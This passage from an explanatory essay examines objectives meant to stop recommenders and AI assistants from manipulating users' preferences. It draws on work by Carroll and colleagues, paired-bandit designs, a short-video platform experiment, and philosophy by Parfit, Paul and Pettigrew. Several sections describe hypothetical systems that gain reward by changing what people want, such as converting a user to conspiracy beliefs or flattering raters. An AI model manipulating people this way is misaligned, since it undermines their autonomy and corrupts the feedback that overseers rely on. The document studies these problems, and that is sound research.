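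In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues put both methods in one family, which judges each moment by the preferences the person would have had without the system. They use an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that this doesn't rule out influence. In it, a man called Derek has the great ambition of his life to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he took it up. Left alone, he never takes it up and so keeps the ambition. A system that judges by these natural preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now finds every day of it miserable. The change in what Derek wants is a side effect of giving him what he wanted before, not something the system aims for.

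A stricter rule would forbid any departure from the natural development of preferences. In most of that paper's examples, the only policy this rule allows is to do nothing.

### When the choice model or the baseline is wrong

The penalty depends on inferring users' preferences accurately. Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the network false values of β, so that its assumptions about how consistently users with different tastes choose were wrong. Its preference estimates remained almost as good as the best possible ones, though larger errors in β made them worse. Its predictions of users' choices also got worse as the choice model became less accurate, so a company could treat poor predictions as a warning that the model is wrong.

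That warning would fail on the subscription page, where a choice model that omits the default effect can fit the sales perfectly by inferring that 58% of buyers want the annual plan. If the company later preselects the monthly plan and annual sales fall to 28%, the same model would infer that 30% of buyers have changed their minds. The recommender would then be penalized for a preference shift that never happened. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce identical choices. They found that this caused no problem in their simulation, but the wrong model they tested misjudged only the size of β and left out no cause of people's choices.

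The random recommender is a doubtful stand-in for having no recommender. Without a recommender, people would search, follow friends or close the app, and few would read a random selection of the site's posts. A random feed also reflects whatever people upload. If 70% of the posts are celebrity gossip, so is 70% of the feed, and a taste for gossip acquired from it would count as natural. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the random recommender moved most users' preferences part of the way around the circle, towards a region where the researchers had made users' choices more consistent, but nothing makes that region a better standard than the preferences users started with.

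Random content can also be harmful. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) describes an objective that trades clicks against harm as users' preferences change, instead of penalising the change itself. On the paper's data for the action genre, the proposed policy had a click probability of 0.810 and a harm probability of 0.055, compared with 0.487 and 0.162 for a uniform policy. A recommender that stayed close to the preferences people develop under uniform recommendations could therefore cause some of the same harm.

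### Welcome changes and unchanged preferences

Both methods also block changes that people would be glad of. The numbers from the news site example could equally apply to a maths tutor. Suppose a student values proofs at 0.2 before a good course and 0.9 after it, and would have valued them at 0.3 without it. The student values easy puzzles at 0.6 throughout. The penalised tutor scores puzzles at 0.60 and proofs at 0.47, so it chooses puzzles. A path-specific tutor that protects the student's tastes uses the 0.3 value for proofs, so it chooses puzzles by a wider margin. The formula can't distinguish the student from the reader with a taste for celebrity stories, because their numbers are the same.

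Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that such objectives give up any improvement beyond what would have happened anyway. For educational software or a therapy chatbot, that improvement may be the main reason to use it. The 2022 paper acknowledges that its list of safe shifts is incomplete and will penalise some harmless recommenders. Designers could add to the list, for instance, the way students' tastes develop under a good human teacher, but someone would then have to decide which teachers are good.

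The subscription bandit has the opposite problem, since neither method restrains it. Buyers' present, initial and natural preferences are identical, so a purchase has the same value under all three and both distances are zero. The bandit therefore keeps choosing the annual default. A path-specific objective that protects preferences makes no difference either, because the default doesn't influence purchases by changing preferences. If the company protected the buyer's choice of plan instead, both pages would get the same score and the bandit would have nothing to learn from.

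The rewritten objective rewards items that people also valued initially only because Carroll and colleagues equate engagement with an item's value to the user. The company in the example measures sales instead, so the objective would not necessarily penalize this bandit. The mistaken choice model might still restrain the bandit by accident, because it treats the effect of the default as a change of preference, but a better choice model would remove that restraint.

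### Budgets and session limits

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a budget for preference change instead of a penalty. With a penalty, enough extra engagement can outweigh any amount of change. The budget allows a policy only if the person's preferences stay within a fixed divergence from how they would have developed under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. The person must also endorse the whole course of events afterwards, judging by the preferences they end up with. Bob the conspiracy believer would probably endorse his own conversion, so the budget would have to prevent it.

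Kanwal and Tran also represent beliefs separately from preferences, and the algorithm's actions separately from the way designers present them. A preselected box would be part of the presentation, so the model would represent it, but a budget on preference change still wouldn't limit it. They offer the scheme as a starting point and report no experiment.

Another approach is to penalise behaviour that a platform can record directly. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender built from two bandits, PutIn and PutOut. PutIn gets a reward of +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. PutOut gets +1 when the user stays away from content and −1 for prolonged use. In the *paired* version, each response from the user updates both bandits.

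Their simulated users are reinforcement learners too. Each combines a habitual part, which repeats whatever has been rewarding, with a planning part, which considers later consequences. A short visit has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and long visits can have unpleasant after-effects. In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, an earlier version of this work, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) found that a single bandit rewarded for acceptance learned which content users responded to most and drew them into overuse. Many more users became addicted when their model of the world left out the healthy alternative.

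Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, and compared their design with a recommender made of two PutIn bandits. Under that recommender, users who found most of the content addictive usually became addicted. Users who found little of it addictive gradually left, and few of either kind settled into moderate use. Adding PutOut reduced addiction, but over time many users stopped using the platform. Slowing PutIn's learning improved the results by giving PutOut time to adapt. Paired training reduced addiction substantially in every group and kept more people in moderate use, reportedly without a loss of engagement. The result held with 16 content types instead of four, though some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

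This design avoids having to infer preferences, because the platform records session length. However, it treats every long session as harmful, including one spent on a good film. It also wouldn't prevent a recommender from changing someone's politics in ten minutes a day.

### An intervention on real users

Nobody appears to have published a test of a preference penalty on real users. The closest experiment concerns overuse, and its result is a reason to worry about adding safeguards to a recommender that still learns from engagement. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores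 between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the extra promotion ended. The effect is large given that only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

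Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to what the recommender learned from the reminders. It had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked, and because they rarely saw any, their behaviour gave no evidence that they wanted more. Users responded to the reminders in new ways, and the recommender then showed them more videos of a similar kind. The platform had added a message against late-night viewing but still rewarded the recommender for viewing, so users' responses to the message became training data for increasing it.

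Livella and colleagues' design differs in this respect, because PutOut receives a lower reward when people stay too long. Whether that would be enough on a real platform is unknown. A penalty on preference change would face a further difficulty with the users in this experiment. According to Luo and colleagues, these users already liked celebrity videos and the recommender merely discovered this, but the records would look much the same if the campaign had created the preference.

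## Which preferences should judge an influence

The penalties in the previous section judge an influence by the preferences a person had before it or would have had without it. Designers could instead use the preferences the person reports during the influence or afterwards. Preferences from different times can conflict, as in an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to overrule either her earlier instruction or her later one.

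### Normative ambiguity

In the dynamic reward decision process described earlier, each cognitive state θ has its own reward function. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward when every step is scored with θ's reward function, including steps at which the person would be in some other state. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach.

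Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense. Before his conversion, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but afterwards he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing.

Most people would probably side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energises her, and she then rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana, though the trainer may be paternalistic if it ignores what she wants while tired. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based on these numbers alone can both leave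 Bob alone and nudge Diana.

One can reply that the numbers are incomplete because they omit whatever makes a workout better than a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues accept that this partly explains the problem, but doubt that anyone could get people to express everything relevant as rewards.

### Eight objectives compared

The table lists the eight objectives under comparison. The first seven sum rewards over the steps, except the myopic one, which counts a single step. As before, θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t.

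| Objective | Preferences that judge step t | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at the time, θₜ | The person living through a moment should judge it. | The system can gain by making people easier to please. |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with, θ_H | People often judge better in hindsight. | Only the influenced person's verdict counts. |
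| Initial reward | Those the person started with, θ₀ | If later preferences don't count, changing them should bring no gain. | It can lock old preferences in, and can still favour changing them. |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at step t without the system | People change anyway, so this should avoid lock-in. | It gives up improvements on the natural course, and can still favour influence. |
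| Constrained real-time reward | θₜ, but only policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged are allowed | This rules out all influence. | Often the only allowed policy is to do nothing. |
| Myopic reward | θₜ, for the present step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change people. | Influence that raises reward at once remains, and the system is less capable. |
| Privileged reward | One fixed set, θ*, that the designers consider correct | If some preferences are the right ones, they should judge. | Someone has to choose them, and pursuing them can still change the person. |
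| ParetoUD | Every reachable θ, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | No version of the person loses by the system's existence. | Often the only allowed policy is to do nothing. |

Real-time and final reward share a weakness, because the system helps shape the preferences used to evaluate it under both. The problem is worse with final reward. Real-time reward favours converting Bob only with a horizon of three or more steps, but final reward favours it with a horizon of one, because it uses the converted Bob's 100 in place of the original Bob's −100. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

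Judging influence by a person's initial preferences prevents this but can lock people into those preferences. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns a client's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It will then encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have questioned them himself. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because he may confirm the ones the system has kept in place. The philosopher Shemmer argues that a desire that gives us reasons to act also gives us reasons to keep it. If so, some resistance to change is a normal part of caring about anything, but a person without such an assistant has to supply all of that resistance himself.

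### The poet who will hate being a poet

Judging an influence by initial preferences can also favour destroying those preferences, as we can see by adding numbers to the case of Derek, the reluctant poet. Suppose that while he has the ambition, he values each day as a poet at 10 and any other day at 0. Once he is a poet, he values each day as a poet at −10.

If the assistant leaves Derek alone for ten days, he writes nothing, keeps his ambition, and the total is 0. If it pushes him into poetry on the first day and keeps him there, the total under his initial preferences is 10 × 10 = 100, so by those preferences this is the better policy. But Derek holds them only on the first day. Under the preferences he has on each day, the total is 10 − 9 × 10 = −80. Even if each later day were worth −1,000 to him at the time, the total under his initial preferences would still be 100.

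Leaving later preferences out of the score doesn't prevent Derek's change of heart, because the change is only a side effect. Final reward produces an even stranger result, since the best policy in Carroll and colleagues' version keeps Derek in poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. His ambition returns, and he approves of all the days he hated at the time.

In their other example of this effect, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a system can get him to two only by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks the amount he originally wanted, but he is worried and thinks it is too little.

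Suppose we want the system to leave both Bob and Derek alone. Real-time reward over a long horizon leaves Derek alone but converts Bob. Initial, natural and myopic reward leave Bob alone but push Derek into poetry, and final reward leaves neither man alone. A privileged objective works for both only if the designers use the preferences Bob had before the influence and the preferences Derek would have after it. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, but they also leave Diana on the couch.

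### When every version of the person must agree

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ judges every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where π_noop always does nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that no other passing policy can improve on for some θ without making it worse for another.

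The rule does allow some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the assistant to persuade Taylor either way, but it doesn't determine which.

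Inaction always passes, because it is at least as good as itself, and in many cases nothing else passes. The original Bob rates three steps of inaction at 30. A single conspiracy theory in those steps would lower his total to −80, so he vetoes it, however much the believer would enjoy it.

This kind of veto hinders teaching and therapy, which often begin with someone who doesn't yet value the result. If a bored student rates any exercise below doing nothing, the tutor can't set one, even if the student would love the subject within a month. A client who sees nothing wrong with his drinking can veto every conversation about it. People who will probably never exist also get a veto. A state counts as reachable if any policy could produce it, so if a malicious tutor could teach a student to hate mathematics, that hypothetical student can veto what a good tutor does. Designers could leave such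 states out, but then they would be choosing whose preferences count, which the rule was meant to avoid.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Parfit on past and present desires

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem: how a person should choose when their desires change. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice and paying regularly into a fund for it, until a new passion takes over and he no longer cares. He had wanted Venice saved even if he later lost interest, unlike someone who wants to swim tonight only if they still feel like it then. If desires count equally whenever in his life he has them, and long-held ones count for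 more, it could be irrational for him to stop paying. Parfit finds this implausible.

One explanation is that he changed his mind about what was worth wanting, so he can ignore a desire that rested on an ideal he now rejects. But the same reasoning applies to future desires. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and risk, and expects to value security and status in twenty years. If the young man thinks those future values are worthless, he can't give them the same weight as values he thinks are justified. Parfit concludes that when reasons rest on values or ideals, a rational person gives priority to their present values or ideals.

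This view favours the person as they are when the system acts. Because the present keeps moving, it protects Bob until his conversion and then gives authority to the believer, so a system that can change people can also change whom it has to obey. Part of Parfit's reply would be that present values include views about change. If I expect to grow wiser, I already have reason to trust my later judgement, and if I expect a change to corrupt me, I can side with my earlier values. A student can therefore welcome a future love of proofs, while the original Bob condemns his future beliefs. This reply doesn't help once Bob has changed, because he will think he has grown wiser.

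Giving past desires more authority would help Bob, but philosophers disagree about whether past desires have any. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's argument that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. The speaker in the University of Oxford's *Past Desires and Well-being* argues that even people who think well-being consists of getting what one wants must deny that fulfilling desires one no longer has adds to it.

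### Paul on transformative experience

L. A. Paul's work raises the further problem that people may not know enough to judge a change in advance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* explains that she distinguishes two kinds of transformation. Tasting durian for the first time teaches someone what it is like and how much they value it, while becoming a parent also changes their core preferences and goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reserves the term for experiences that both teach and change a person in these ways. Carroll and colleagues summarise Paul's view as being that there is no rational basis for a decision that changes the self.

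But prospective parents can ask other parents how their lives and values changed, and a platform with millions of users could predict such changes even more accurately. Paul answers that nobody else's testimony can tell you what being you will be like afterwards. This is a good reply if choosing well requires imagining the result, but people also choose based on commitments, such as a belief that they ought to give a child a home. The problem is also less severe for most of what a recommender does, because a listener can try jazz for an evening and stop.

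### Pettigrew on choosing for changing selves

Richard Pettigrew thinks that choices that change the chooser's values can be rational. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he recalls that he wrote a book about them after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. He proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and choosing by a weighted average of their values.

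*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) applies this to a test by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person would judge themselves better off afterwards, given enough evidence and time and no biases. Paul and Sunstein later objected that a nudge can pass this test by changing the values the person uses to judge it. Pettigrew argues that asking the person both before and after the nudge doesn't solve the problem. His example is two imaginary people deciding whether to adopt. The last row gives the present self three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter.

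| | Happy parent: child-free life | Happy parent: life with a child | Unhappy parent: child-free life | Unhappy parent: life with a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before deciding | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| Value after adopting | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| Weighted value when deciding | 12 | 38 | 120 | 99 |

The child-free lives keep their initial values in the last row, because someone who doesn't adopt doesn't change. The unhappy parent prefers adopting before and after, so a nudge towards adoption passes the repaired test. But the nudge takes this person from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. Pettigrew therefore asks whether the weighted values favour the nudge both before and after, a test that rules out nudging the unhappy parent.

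The result for the happy parent is harder to accept, because it would be legitimate for a government to nudge someone who now prefers to remain child-free into parenthood. With these numbers, the weighted values at the time of deciding favour adoption unless the future self gets less than a thirtieth of the weight. The same reasoning might justify almost any conversion by a system that made people fanatically satisfied. Pettigrew can reply that the person sets the weights, and may give little to a self whose values seem alien and none to one whose values are morally abhorrent. But he acknowledges that outsiders find these weights hard to discover and that many people have never set them.

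The weights may change too, which seems to bring the original problem back. Pettigrew answers that when we choose on behalf of other people, we should give their interests some weight, but we don't have to adopt the weights they would use in our place. He thinks the same is true when we choose for our past and future selves.

The unhappy parent is also a counterexample to ParetoUD. Every version of this person ranks parenthood above the child-free life, so ParetoUD would require the nudge. Carroll and colleagues use the reverse of this case to argue against real-time reward. Before being influenced, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Afterwards, the person rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, but real-time reward favours influence because the influenced self's rating of 20 is higher than the original self's rating of 5. Carroll and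 colleagues think a system should respect a preference that all the selves share, while Pettigrew gives more importance to how much each self values its life.

Their disagreement depends on whether ratings from different selves are on the same scale. If they are, the unhappy parent should stay child-free, but people would also have a motive to exaggerate. If the original Bob knew that a rating of −100 wouldn't prevent his conversion, he could report −1,000, and the believer could raise his own rating in response.

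### Preferences about how one changes

Another approach is to ask people how they want to change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that the penalties and path-specific objectives of the previous section can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They say a recommender must learn its users' *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, to do so. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them.

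People also care about what causes their preferences to change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these concerns "preference-change preferences" and distinguishes permissible change from manipulation. Most people welcome changes that come from their own learning but object when somebody else deliberately changes their preferences without permission.

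Meta-preferences would distinguish the maths student from the reader of celebrity stories, even though the numbers were the same in both cases. The student took the course hoping to enjoy proofs, while the reader may never have wanted a taste for gossip. Carroll and colleagues agree that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly. Kanwal and Tran would use meta-preferences to limit which policies a system may follow, instead of adding them to its reward.

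Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get around this by changing the meta-preferences first. They don't know how easy that would be, but they expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that wish. Changing meta-preferences first would also tend to take a longer plan, so a short planning horizon gives some protection.

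Sometimes people have no settled preference by which to judge an influence. *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) discusses people facing hard choices, such as whether to become a lawyer, who have not yet decided how to weigh their values. The paper calls the freedom to settle this for oneself "formative autonomy" and warns that a nudge may violate it. Asking these people for their meta-preferences could also violate it if the wording of the question determined their answer.

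### Consent, control and limits on means

These difficulties make it tempting to regulate how a system influences people without deciding whose preferences are right. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change the user and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct mistakes.

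Relying on consent gives authority to whichever version of the user is asked. If Alice's first instruction binds her, her earlier self decides, and if she can cancel it at any time, her present self does. A waiting period is a compromise, but someone has to choose its length. The consent request is also a page with a default and wording, which a learner rewarded for agreement can optimize as the subscription bandit optimized the order page. User control has a similar limit, because the setting depends on when the user chooses it. Bob could use a slider for political content to turn conspiracy theories off before he believes them, or to turn them up afterward.

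Limits on means, such as bans on deceit and hidden steering, do more to avoid the choice, because nobody has to decide first which version of Bob or Diana is the real one. These limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because they use facts that the reward numbers leave out. A trainer can openly suggest a workout and give true reasons for it, while a system that converts Bob would probably have to show him falsehoods.

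People still disagree about which means to forbid. Ashton and Franklin hold that someone can be manipulated while knowing exactly how the manipulation works, so disclosure may not be enough. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, examines the worry that nudging undermines a person's ability to reason well, which could apply to open nudges too. A feed can also mislead people with true stories by selecting only those that support the same conclusion.

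Honest means can also lead to bad results. An assistant could encourage Derek to write without telling him anything false, and he would be just as miserable. It could warn him that he will probably hate a writer's life and let him decide. That may well be the best it can do, but Derek would be deciding while he still has the ambition.
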